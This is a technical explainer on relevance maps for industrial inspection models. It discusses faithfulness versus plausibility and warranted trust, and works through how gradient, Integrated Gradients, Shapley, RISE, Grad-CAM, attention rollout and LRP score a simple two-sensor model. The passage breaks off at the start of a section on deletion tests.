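# Relevance maps as evidence for trust in safety-critical industrial models, and how to test whether they are faithful

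## What a relevance map claims and what trust would require

A relevance map, also called an attribution map or saliency map, is a set of scores intended to show how much each input to a trained model contributed to one of its outputs. In factory inspection the inputs are pixels, and the map usually appears as a heatmap, a coloured layer on top of the photograph. Suppose a model classifies a steel part as defective, and the inspector's screen shows a photograph of the part with a red patch over a scratch. The inspector can see the scratch too, so will naturally conclude that the model rejected the part because of it, and may then conclude that the factory can rely on the model from now on. Engineers make the same kind of argument for models that inspect silicon wafers, predict how long an engine will last, monitor furnaces and chemical plants, or support aviation systems.

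A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. No person writes its decision rule. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the weights until the model's outputs mostly match the known answers for a set of examples, such as photographs that inspectors have marked "good" or "defective". An ordinary image classifier can have several million weights, and an engineer can't tell from reading them why the model classified a particular part as defective.

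This creates a demand for post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training by a method separate from the model's own prediction. Most relevance maps are post-hoc. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and others cover a region of the image and measure how much the output changes. When the model reads sensors instead of images, the methods score sensors or moments in time. The model's verdict on a part is the same whether or not anyone computes the map, so a wrong map does not reduce the model's accuracy and can go unnoticed for a long time.

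### Plausibility and faithfulness

The map is plausible because its red patch looks right to the inspector, but whether it is faithful depends on the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language software, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. A map can cover the scratch even though the model reacted to glare beside it. A faithful map of a bad model may highlight the part's serial number, which an inspector could easily mistake for a fault in the map. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads an explanation of a prediction about reoffending and believes that it describes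 how the model reached the prediction.

They also invent a system to show that a heatmap can be useful without being at all faithful. The system classifies text and displays a heatmap over the words. It highlights random content words when the classification is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the heatmaps that highlight content words more convincing, so they accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones, and their performance improves. The heatmap helps users spot errors even though, by design, it gives a false account of what the model used.

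Expert opinion of a map therefore measures only plausibility. Experts can't judge whether a map is faithful unless they already know how the model decided, in which case they wouldn't need the map. Jacovi and Goldberg extend the objection to human-supplied labels, since an explanation method has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. This weakens a common check in inspection, which measures how well the heatmap overlaps an expert's outline of the defect. If the model rejected a scratched part because of an oil stain, a faithful map will miss the outline and score badly.

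A heatmap marks some inputs as mattering more to the model's output than others. One can test this claim about the model by erasing the highest-scoring inputs and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass such tests everywhere, because an explanation is an approximation and must lose some information. They therefore want faithfulness measured by degree, for a particular model and task or for a region of inputs. They want the same tests applied to models presented as "inherently interpretable".

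### A definition with two conditions

"Real reasoning process" is hard to define. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a narrower definition. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that develops language models with built-in explanations. The definition starts with a stated family of interventions (changes that someone will make to the input or to the model's internal values) and a tolerance, ξ. An attribution is faithful, relative to that family and tolerance, if it meets two conditions.

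The first is agreement. The scores must predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If *p* is the change in output that the scores imply and *d* is the change that occurs when the model runs on the altered input, then agreement requires

|*d* − *p*| ≤ ξ

As an invented example, suppose the model's score for "defective" is 4.0 and the map attributes 2.5 of that to the scratch. An engineer covers the scratch and runs the model again. If the score falls to 1.4, the observed drop is 2.6 and the gap between prediction and result is 0.1, so the map passes at a tolerance of 0.3. If the score falls only to 3.6, the observed drop is 0.4 and the gap is 2.1, so the map fails even if its red patch fits the scratch exactly.

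The second condition, validity, is that the model encountered such interventions in training or that its developers explicitly prepared it for them. If a classifier has only processed complete photographs, its response to a grey square in the middle of a steel plate is unpredictable, and it might treat the square as a new defect. Its output would then reflect how the model extrapolates more than it reflects the scratch underneath.

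Madsen and colleagues sort the familiar methods by these two conditions. Gradient-based maps tend to fail the agreement condition, because a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change, while the engineer wants to know what happens when the scratch is gone. Methods that cover or replace inputs tend to fail the validity condition, because the usual replacements are unlike anything in the training data.

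The definition suits Guide Labs' own product, which the company trained on masked text so that masking would be a valid intervention. Taken strictly, the definition disqualifies nearly every post-hoc map of a standard inspection model. That seems too severe for everyday use, because a map that predicts the effects of many different interventions is still informative about the model. But stating the interventions and the tolerance in advance takes little effort, and it makes "the map is faithful" a falsifiable claim. An engineer who also wants the interventions to be valid can train the classifier further on partly covered images. This produces a slightly different model, and its maps explain only that model.

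### Trust and warranted trust

Even if a relevance map is faithful, whether anyone should trust the model depends on what they would be trusting it to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) treats trust as a belief that a model will keep to some contract, held by a person who stands to lose if it does not. The paper insists on making the contract and its context explicit. For example, "the model is good at scratches" is too vague, but "the model rejects every scratch longer than two millimetres on this part, under this line's lighting" is specific enough to check whether the model meets it.

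A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person's trust in the model is warranted if this capability causes the trust. The test is whether the trust would change if someone changed the model's capability. The paper's example is a polished user interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but a user whose confidence comes from the interface would stay confident if the model got worse. That trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and nobody comes to harm.

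The same test applies to heatmaps. If an engineer quietly replaces the inspection model with a much poorer one and the heatmaps still cover the scratches, an inspector who trusted the model because of its heatmaps will go on trusting it. Trust based on heatmaps is warranted only if they change when the model's ability changes.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust. In the first, the user understands how the model reaches its decisions, and this matches the user's prior idea of how such decisions should be made. The second relies on the model's behaviour, as when a doctor earns trust through a long record of correct diagnoses. This route requires a trustworthy evaluation, above all one whose test cases resemble those the model will handle in use. A relevance map belongs to the first route. It can also produce warranted distrust, which may be its more dependable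 use. For example, a single faithful map showing that a model rejects parts because of their serial numbers would give an engineer good reason to distrust the model.

### Four steps from map to trust

The argument from the red patch to reliance on the model has four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **The map looks right.** The evidence is the judgement of people who know the parts, or overlap with defects that they have marked.
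2. **The map reflects what this model uses.** This takes experiments on the model: change inputs, or change the model, and compare the result with what the map implies.
3. **What the model uses is the right evidence.** This takes knowledge of how the fault arises and how the data came about, together with tests in which the usual companions of the fault are absent.
4. **The model is therefore safe across its operating domain**, the range of conditions in which the system is approved to work. This takes failure rates measured across that whole range, and an account of what happens when the model is wrong.

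The US standards institute, NIST (2021), separates some of the same matters in its four principles for explainable AI. The system must provide an explanation, users must be able to understand it, and it must correctly reflect how the system produced its output. The system must also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and with sufficient confidence. None of these principles covers whether the output is based on the right evidence.

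That gap matters because a model can rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the data but have no dependable link to the fault or hazard. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

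They also built a toy case. A small network learned to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the shapes moved. At least three rules would have fitted the training images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also fit test images with the same arrangement, so a high test score doesn't show which rule the network learned. A heatmap might not show this either, because a red patch on the star is compatible with all three.

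Industrial data also contain shortcuts. WM-811K is a public collection of wafer maps, grids that record which chips on a silicon wafer failed. In *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, Tolani (2026) erased every failure from 25,513 of these maps, leaving only the layout of the chips, and trained a network to identify the type of defect. The network reached a macro-F1 of 0.383. (Macro-F1 is a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the defect types; 1 is perfect.) Guessing would give 0.125, and the complete maps gave 0.856. For ring-shaped defects along the wafer's edge, the layout alone gave 0.900, compared with 0.972 when the failures were visible. For scratches, the layout gave only 0.207.

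Tolani is right to call this only a possible shortcut, because some layouts may be prone to certain defects, which would give the link a physical basis. The experiment shows that a network trained on complete maps could rely on the layout, and that a good score on this benchmark cannot rule this out. It does not show that such a network actually relies on it.

In a second industrial case, the model did take the shortcut. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined a simple anomaly detector on product photographs. Its pixel maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but the detector also relied on irrelevant fine-grained detail. When the researchers switched to a smoother method of resizing the images, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

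### The case for heatmaps in manufacturing

Many engineers nonetheless see relevance maps as a central part of trustworthy industrial AI. In *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026) argue that an operator who receives only the word "defective" has little to work with. A map gives the operator visible evidence to check against their knowledge of the material, and an auditor can review it later. It may also reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing. They conclude that explanation methods can turn black-box models into "transparent, auditable, and trustworthy tools".

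They tried this on three tasks. A small classifier sorted photographs of pump castings into good and defective, a detector drew boxes around defects on steel sheet, and an anomaly detector trained only on healthy machine sounds flagged recordings that differed from them. For the castings, the maps highlighted blowholes, cracks and uneven texture. For the steel, they concentrated inside the boxes annotators drew. These results are good evidence that the maps are plausible.

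One experiment on the model does bear on whether the maps reflect what it uses. When the researchers masked the defective region of a casting, the classifier's confidence dropped substantially. But the paper doesn't report the size of the drop, and the researchers rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 before display. A rescaled map still ranks the regions of an image but no longer predicts how far the output should fall, so nobody can check agreement in the sense of Madsen and colleagues.

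Ahangar and colleagues infer that the models use the right evidence mostly from the match between the maps and the visible defects, which assumes that the maps are faithful. Their most useful observation counts against this conclusion, because some maps of glossy steel partly highlighted reflections in the background. They rightly present this as a reason to improve the data. They also acknowledge that they set aside quantitative measures of explanation quality and studies with operators, and they call the maps "complementary, not definitive".

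The paper asserts safety across an operating domain without demonstrating it. It describes the casting classifier as suitable for deployment because of the explanations, without testing it under changed lighting, cameras or suppliers. The steel detector's predicted boxes overlapped the true ones by an average of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper describes this as enough to make the detector's localisation plausible.

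The sound recordings show most clearly how an explanation can fall short of a reason for trust. The detector was 89% accurate overall, and Ahangar and colleagues explain its decisions with SHAP, a method that divides an output among the input features. They say that loudness is a dominant driver of the alarms, which fits what engineers know about failing bearings. In their table of ten recordings, loudness is the feature furthest from normal in four of the five faulty machines, but it is not among the top SHAP contributors for any of the five. The physical explanation therefore fits how faulty machines differ from healthy ones better than it fits what the detector responds to. The detector also classed two of the five recordings of healthy machines as abnormal, and the table lists contributing features for these false alarms in the same format as for the real faults.

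## How relevance maps are computed

SHAP, which Ahangar and colleagues used to explain their sound detector, is one of several common methods for computing a relevance map. These methods can give very different scores for the same model and input, even when the software has no bugs. A model small enough to work out by hand shows why.

Suppose two sensors watch a machine for the same fault. Engineers have scaled their readings, *p* and *t*, so that 0 is normal and 1 is a clear sign of the fault. The model adds the readings and caps the total at 1 to get an alarm score:

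*f*(*p*, *t*) = min(1, *p* + *t*)

Both sensors now read 1, so the alarm score is 1. The sensors are redundant, because either one alone would have raised the score that far. To calculate how much each sensor contributed, several methods need a reference input that stands for "nothing present". Here the reference input is *p* = *t* = 0, which gives an alarm score of 0.

Eight methods for computing relevance maps are described below. A forward pass is one run of the model, and a backward pass works back from the output to the inputs, as training software does when it adjusts the weights.

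| Method | What it needs | Cost of one map | Question it answers | Scores for *p* and *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivatives | One forward and one backward pass | Would a tiny change in this input alter the output? | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives and a reference input | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | How does the change since the reference divide, if all inputs change together? | 0.5 and 0.5 |
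| Occlusion | Outputs and a replacement value | One run per covered region | What would the output lose without this input? | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | Outputs and a rule for absent inputs | 2ⁿ runs for *n* inputs, or a sample of them | What does this input add, averaged over every order of adding them? | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| RISE | Outputs and a replacement value | One run per random mask, with many masks | How high is the output, on average, when this input is visible? | 1 and 1 |
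| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer and its derivatives | One forward and one backward pass | Where are the patterns that raise this score? | 0 and 0 |
| Attention rollout | The attention weights of a transformer | One forward pass | From which inputs could attention have carried information? | Not determined by *f* |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | The weights and activations of every layer | One forward and one backward pass | How does the output divide when it passes back through the layers? | 0 to 0.5 each, depending on the rule and the network |

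Each score is a correct answer to the question beside it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and that a disagreement between two maps is informative about the model only to the extent that the maps share assumptions.

### The plain gradient

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. For input *i* it is the derivative ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, and a heatmap usually shows its absolute value at each pixel.

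When both sensors read 1, their total is 2, well above the cap. If *p* rises to 1.01 or falls to 0.99, the alarm score is still 1. Both derivatives are therefore 0, and the map is blank. The blank map correctly shows an engineer that a small drift in one sensor would not affect the alarm, but it is useless to an operator who wants to know what set the alarm off.

A gradient can be 0 for a feature that changed the output, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) treat as a basic defect in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their example is the one-input function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU is a common step in neural networks that turns negative numbers into 0. As *x* goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0. This breaks a condition they call sensitivity, which says that if an input differs from the reference in only one feature and the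 outputs also differ, that feature should get a nonzero score. An image classifier that is almost certain of its answer can have the same problem, particularly if the map is computed for a probability, which can't rise above 1.

A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains that in a linear model the gradient is just the pixel's weight, which is the same whether or not the feature is present in the photograph. Multiplying by the input fixes that, but each of the two sensors still scores 1 × 0 = 0. SmoothGrad, another variant, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each sensor, the total falls below the cap in about 8% of the copies. The derivative is 1 in those copies and 0 in the rest, so each sensor scores about 0.08.

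### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed Integrated Gradients to get around the flat region. Instead of measuring the gradient only at the input *x*, the method measures it all along a straight line from the reference input *x′*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

Here α is the position on the line, from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. For the two sensors, both readings equal α at every point, so their total is 2α. Until α reaches 0.5 the total is below the cap and each derivative is 1. After that, each derivative is 0. The score for *p* is therefore

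IGₚ = (1 − 0) × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.5

and *t* gets the same. The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the alarm score at the input and at the reference. Integrated Gradients always has this property, called completeness, and it gives each score a meaning as a share of a known total.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, which can be inaccurate when there are too few. With 20 points, nine fall below the cap and the tenth falls exactly on it, where standard software gives a derivative of 0. Each sensor then scores 0.45, and the total is 0.9 instead of 1. With 300 points, each scores 0.497. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to compare the total with the known difference and add points if the two don't match.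 This comparison takes less computation than most other checks on a relevance map.

A relevance map explains one output at a time. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows ten Integrated Gradients maps for a single handwritten 8, one for each digit the classifier could have chosen. Similarly, an inspection model that sorts parts into several defect types has a separate map for each type, so a report that shows only one map should name the type it explains.

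### Occlusion, Shapley values and RISE

Some methods need no derivatives. They remove inputs and rerun the model, so they work even when a supplier keeps the model's internals secret.

Occlusion, the simplest method, replaces one region of the input with a neutral value and records the drop in the output. Setting only *p* to 0 gives *f*(0, 1) = 1, a drop of 0, and the same holds for *t*. A maintenance planner can conclude that either sensor alone could fail without silencing this alarm. But setting both to 0 gives *f*(0, 0) = 0, a drop of 1. The size of the covered region matters in photographs for the same reason. If a small square slides along a long scratch, the rest of the scratch may be enough for the model to reject the part every time, and the scratch will then score close to zero.

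Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a joint payoff among players. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output rises when each input arrives. If *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in the set *S* are present, the score is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

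where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out input *i*. Two sensors have only two orders. If *p* arrives first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and *t* adds nothing. If *t* arrives first, *p* adds nothing. The average for each is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every possible set of inputs, which for 20 sensors means more than a million sets. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a framework that treats six earlier methods as ways of approximating Shapley values. One SHAP algorithm, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of the input sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. Another, TreeSHAP, is exact and fast but works only for models made of decision trees. For photographs, KernelSHAP usually groups the pixels into patches but is still slow. *Playing the Network Backward*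 (2026) reports timings for an image classifier on one graphics processor: 0.02 seconds per image for the gradient, 0.08 for a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and 6.71 for KernelSHAP with 80 patches.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same result for the two redundant sensors, but they can differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(*x₁*, *x₂*), which would suit an alarm that goes off only when two sensors agree. With readings of 1 and 3 and a reference of 0, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the lower reading, because that reading sets the output all along the straight line from the reference to the actual readings. Shapley values give 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

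Shapley values also depend on how an absent input is defined. The interventional version sets absent inputs to reference values, regardless of the other inputs. The conditional version averages over the values that absent inputs usually take alongside the inputs that are present. Suppose that a model reads only *p*, so that *f* = *p*, but that *t* has always equalled *p* in the plant's data, and that faults are so rare that the average alarm score is close to 0. When both equal 1, the interventional version gives 1 to *p* and 0 to *t*. The conditional version gives about 0.5 to each, even though the model never reads *t*, because knowing that *t* = 1 is as good as knowing that *p* = 1.

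That objection to the conditional version seems decisive, at least for anyone who wants to know what the model uses, but the interventional version has to run the model on pairs such as *p* = 1, *t* = 0, which working redundant sensors never produce. These inputs are off-distribution, so they fail Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. Sarpong and Commey describe researchers on both sides and recommend that every paper name the version it used. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem for the two redundant sensors because every point on its line has *p* = *t*. With less convenient data, its line also passes through inputs that no plant would produce.

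RISE hides a random selection of inputs many times and averages the results. If *zᵢ* is 1 when input *i* is visible and 0 when it is hidden, and each input stays visible with probability *q*, the score over *N* random masks is

φᵢ = (1 / *Nq*) × Σ *f*(masked input) × *zᵢ*

With *q* = 0.5, there are four equally likely combinations of the two sensors being visible or hidden. Sensor *p* is visible in two of them and the alarm score is 1 both times, so *p* scores 1, and so does *t*. A third sensor that the model ignores would score 0.75, because three of the four combinations set off the alarm whether or not the third sensor is visible. RISE scores therefore don't add up to the output, and a high score means little until one compares it with the scores of other inputs.

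### The choice of reference input

So far the reference has been 0 for both sensors. If *t* normally reads 0.5 because the part it measures always runs warm, the natural reference is *p* = 0, *t* = 0.5. The alarm score there is already 0.5, so only the remaining 0.5 is divided between the sensors.

On the line from this reference to the input, *p* equals α and *t* equals 0.5 + 0.5α. Their total reaches the cap when α = 1/3, so each derivative is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 after that, which averages to 1/3. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the change in each sensor's reading, so *p* scores 1 × 1/3, or about 0.33, and *t* scores 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17. Shapley values now give 0.25 to each, so the two methods no longer agree, even though only the reference has changed.

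The reference can even reverse the order of importance. Take a score that depends on a bearing's temperature *T* in degrees Celsius, normally 60, and its vibration *v*, normally 0:

*g* = 0.02 × (*T* − 60) + 0.1 × *v*

When *T* = 70 and *v* = 6, the score is 0.8. With a reference of zero for both inputs, temperature gets 0.02 × 70 = 1.4 and vibration gets 0.6. With the normal readings as the reference, temperature gets 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and vibration still gets 0.6. An operator would check the cooling after seeing the first map, but the bearing after seeing the second. The first map is correct, but it compares this machine with one at 0 °C, and operators rarely want that comparison.

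A default reference of zero also makes the scores depend on the choice of units. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) notes that converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius does not change its attributions, provided that the reference is the same absolute temperature. If the engineer leaves the reference at 0 in both versions, the temperature's score is 1.4 in Celsius but 1.76 in Fahrenheit, because 0 °F is about −18 °C.

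Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference that gives an output near zero and carries no signal. The bearing model's output is −1.2 when both inputs are zero, so an all-zero reference fails the first condition, while the normal readings meet it. For object recognition they suggest a black image, but this can fail badly in surface inspection. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between each pixel and its reference, so the pixels of a perfectly black crack score zero even if the model rejected the part because of them.

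Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives, including a blurred copy of the image, the average of the training data, and an average over many references drawn from that data. For a part in a fixed position on a production line, a photograph of a good part seems better than any of these, because the map then shows what the inspector wants to know, which is how the inspected part differs from a good one.

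### Grad-CAM and attention rollout

Some methods draw their map from a layer inside the network. Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, which turn a photograph into a stack of feature maps. Each feature map *Aᵏ* is a coarse grid that records where the network found one learned pattern. Grad-CAM gives each pattern a weight, which is the average derivative of the class score over the *Z* cells of its grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values:

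αₖ = (1/*Z*) × Σ ∂*f*/∂*Aᵏ* (summed over all cells)

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ *Aᵏ*)

Grad-CAM has the same problem as the gradient where the model's output is flat. If the two sensors occupied the two cells of a single feature map, both derivatives would be 0, so the weight would be 0 and the map would be blank.

Grad-CAM's averaging step can also give a positive score to a cell where activity lowers the class score. Suppose that a pattern has an activity of 1 in each of two cells, and that the derivatives are +2 in one cell and −1 in the other. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives and gives both cells a score of 0.5. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each cell by its own derivative and gets 2 and −1. The coarse grid also limits the detail. In a common network that reads photographs 224 pixels wide, the last grid is only seven cells wide, and software stretches it to fit. The shape of a red patch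 over a hairline scratch therefore depends on this stretching as much as on the model.

Attention rollout is for transformers. These networks divide the input into tokens, such as image patches or short stretches of a signal, and in each layer every token draws information from the others in proportions called attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention weights of a layer into one matrix *A*, mix in the identity matrix *I* to represent the part of each token that passes through unchanged, and multiply the results across all *L* layers:

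*Â* = 0.5*A* + 0.5*I*

rollout = *Â*_L × … × *Â*₂ × *Â*₁

Suppose a small transformer takes the two sensors as two tokens and bases its output on a third, summary token. In each layer, the summary token splits its attention equally between the two sensor tokens, and each sensor token attends only to itself. Rollout gives each sensor a share of 0.25 in the summary token after one layer and 0.375 after two. This calculation does not use the function *f*, so the result is the same for every output and would not change even if the model's final step ignored the sensors. Rollout is therefore a poor way to explain why a model chose one type of defect over another.

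*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that attention is only part of a transformer, since normalisation and ordinary network layers also transform the tokens. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout to a standard vision transformer but not to Swin, a popular alternative, because Swin has no summary token and its attention covers only small windows of the image.

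Abnar and Zuidema themselves call for caution. In a small language model, the last layer's rollout scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. But in a larger model that classified sentiment, rollout's correlation with the gradient was only 0.13.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output value and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total relevance to stay the same in every layer:

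*f*(*x*) = … = Σ *R*⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ *R*⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ *R*⁽¹⁾

This is a conservation law, like the one for electric current at a junction. More than one method satisfies it, and Bach and colleagues show that a method can satisfy it without being sensible. They give a formula that conserves relevance perfectly but always gives every input the same sign as the output, so no pixel could count as evidence against a defect.

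The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If neuron *j* has activation *aⱼ* and feeds neuron *k* through weight *wⱼₖ*, then

*Rⱼ* = Σₖ [ *aⱼwⱼₖ* / Σᵢ *aᵢwᵢₖ* ] × *Rₖ*

The sum in the denominator usually includes the neuron's bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its inputs. The bias then receives a share of the relevance, and that share never reaches the inputs.

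The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 3 and −2.9, which sum to 0.1. The basic rule passes back 3/0.1 = 30 and −2.9/0.1 = −29. The epsilon rule adds a small number, ε, to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the neuron passes back 15 and −14.5, and half its relevance disappears. With contributions of 3 and 2, it would lose only 2%. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes this as absorbing relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory. The map is less noisy, but the method no longer conserves relevance exactly.

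The gamma rule favours positive contributions instead. It replaces each weight *w* with *w* + γ*w*⁺, where *w*⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

*Rⱼ* = Σₖ [ *aⱼ*(*wⱼₖ* + γ*wⱼₖ*⁺) / Σᵢ *aᵢ*(*wᵢₖ* + γ*wᵢₖ*⁺) ] × *Rₖ*

As γ grows, negative contributions matter less. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) shows that the γ rule becomes the z⁺ rule in the limit. The z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions and can produce maps that barely depend on the network's later layers.

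To apply these rules to the two sensors, one needs to know how the network computes *f*. Here are two networks that give the same alarm score for all readings of zero or more:

- **Network A:** *f* = 1 − *h*, where *h* = ReLU(1 − *p* − *t*)
- **Network B:** *f* = *h₁* − *h₂*, where *h₁* = ReLU(*p* + *t*) and *h₂* = ReLU(*p* + *t* − 1)

When both sensors read 1, the hidden neuron in Network A is off (*h* = 0), so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and each sensor gets 0. In Network B, *h₁* = 2 and *h₂* = 1, and the basic rule gives them relevances of 2 and −1. *h₁* passes 1 to each sensor, while *h₂* passes −1 to each sensor and +1 to its own constant, so each sensor again ends up with 0.

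The gamma rule gives the two networks different maps, even though they behave identically. With γ = 0.25, each sensor in Network B gets 0.833 through *h₁* and −0.556 through *h₂*, or about 0.28 in total. The total approaches 0.5 as γ grows. In Network A, both sensors get 0 for any γ.

Sundararajan and colleagues object to this on principle. Training can arrive at either network by chance, and they argue that the inputs' scores shouldn't depend on which one it found. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the objection and notes that SHAP does not have this problem. Sarpong and Commey list LRP's standard rules as passing the test, which is inaccurate for the gamma rule but closer to the truth for the basic rule. This is because, as *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out, the basic rule in ReLU networks is roughly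 the gradient multiplied by the input, with an implicit reference of zero. An engineer who wants to know how one particular network reaches its output may not mind the dependence, but the map then reflects the network's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

In practice, "LRP" rarely means a single rule. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) assigns different rules to different types of layer. *LRP Rule Overview*, part of the documentation for the Julia-XAI software, lists the gamma rule for layers near the input, with a default γ of 0.25. Transformers need further changes because their attention and normalisation steps break conservation. Previously, engineers had to write propagation rules for each new model design, but *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a version of LRP that uses the record of operations software already keeps to compute gradients.

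### Similar maps from different calculations

Networks A and B also show that a map can leave out why a sensor scores 0. Their gradient maps are 0 for both sensors. In Network A, the hidden neuron is off, so no gradient reaches the sensors. In Network B, each sensor receives +1 by one route and −1 by another, and the two cancel.

*Playing the Network Backward* turns this observation into a general theory. It describes the backward pass as a game between two players that starts at the output neuron and moves towards the inputs. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues. If the player continues, the game moves to a random neuron in the previous layer, and connections with larger weights are more likely to be followed. If the weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent.

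When both players play optimally, play stops at the neurons that are off. The paper proves that the gradient for an input then equals the amount of play that reaches it on one player's turn minus the amount that reaches it on the other's, with each route weighted by the sizes of its connections. For each sensor, this difference is 0 − 0 in Network A and 1 − 1 in Network B. A second game, in which the players also choose the route, reproduces a family of LRP rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately.

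The heatmap keeps only the final difference for each input, while the game keeps the probability of every route. One can therefore compare two calculations directly, even when their maps look alike. The paper uses the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If *P*(ζ) and *Q*(ζ) are the probabilities of route ζ in two calculations, then

*H* = √(1 − Σ √(*P*(ζ) × *Q*(ζ)))

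The distance is 0 when the route probabilities are identical and 1 when the calculations have no route in common.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output. After the first layer was replaced, the distance between the original and altered calculations jumped to near its value for a fully random network and stayed there. The relevance maps changed much less. For one LRP rule on a vision transformer, the maps before and after full randomisation had a rank correlation of 0.454. Across images, map similarity was almost unrelated to the distance between the calculations, with correlations no stronger than 0.19.

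This does not make the maps trustworthy, because the researchers accept that a map that stays the same after randomisation has failed as a map, and an inspector sees only the map. They also concede that a network does not determine a unique game, so "the backward calculation" is partly a choice of description.

The game has a temperature setting that controls how tightly play concentrates on the strongest routes, and changing it visibly changes the heatmap. On the vision transformer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the share of relevance inside the object's outline from 0.461 to 0.723, with no change to the model. The version that the researchers selected for this measure scored 0.711, against 0.644 for the best existing method. When they erased the highest-scoring pixels first and tracked the model's output, a test where lower is better, the same version scored 7.48, worse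 than the 6.43 of the best LRP variant. Someone preparing heatmaps for an inspection model could use such a setting to make the maps fit the defects more closely, but this might make them less faithful.

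## Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers call the erasure test in that last experiment a deletion test. If a map ranks the inputs correctly, the output should fall quickly as the top-ranked inputs disappear. An engineer carries out the test in five steps:

1. Run the model on the complete input and record the output, *h*₀.
2. Rank the inputs from the highest relevance score to the lowest.
3. Replace the top-ranked input, or the top few, with a fill value such as zero. Run the model again and record *h*₁.
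4. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the original input is left.
5. Plot the outputs against the fraction of the input removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

With *n* equal steps, the area is

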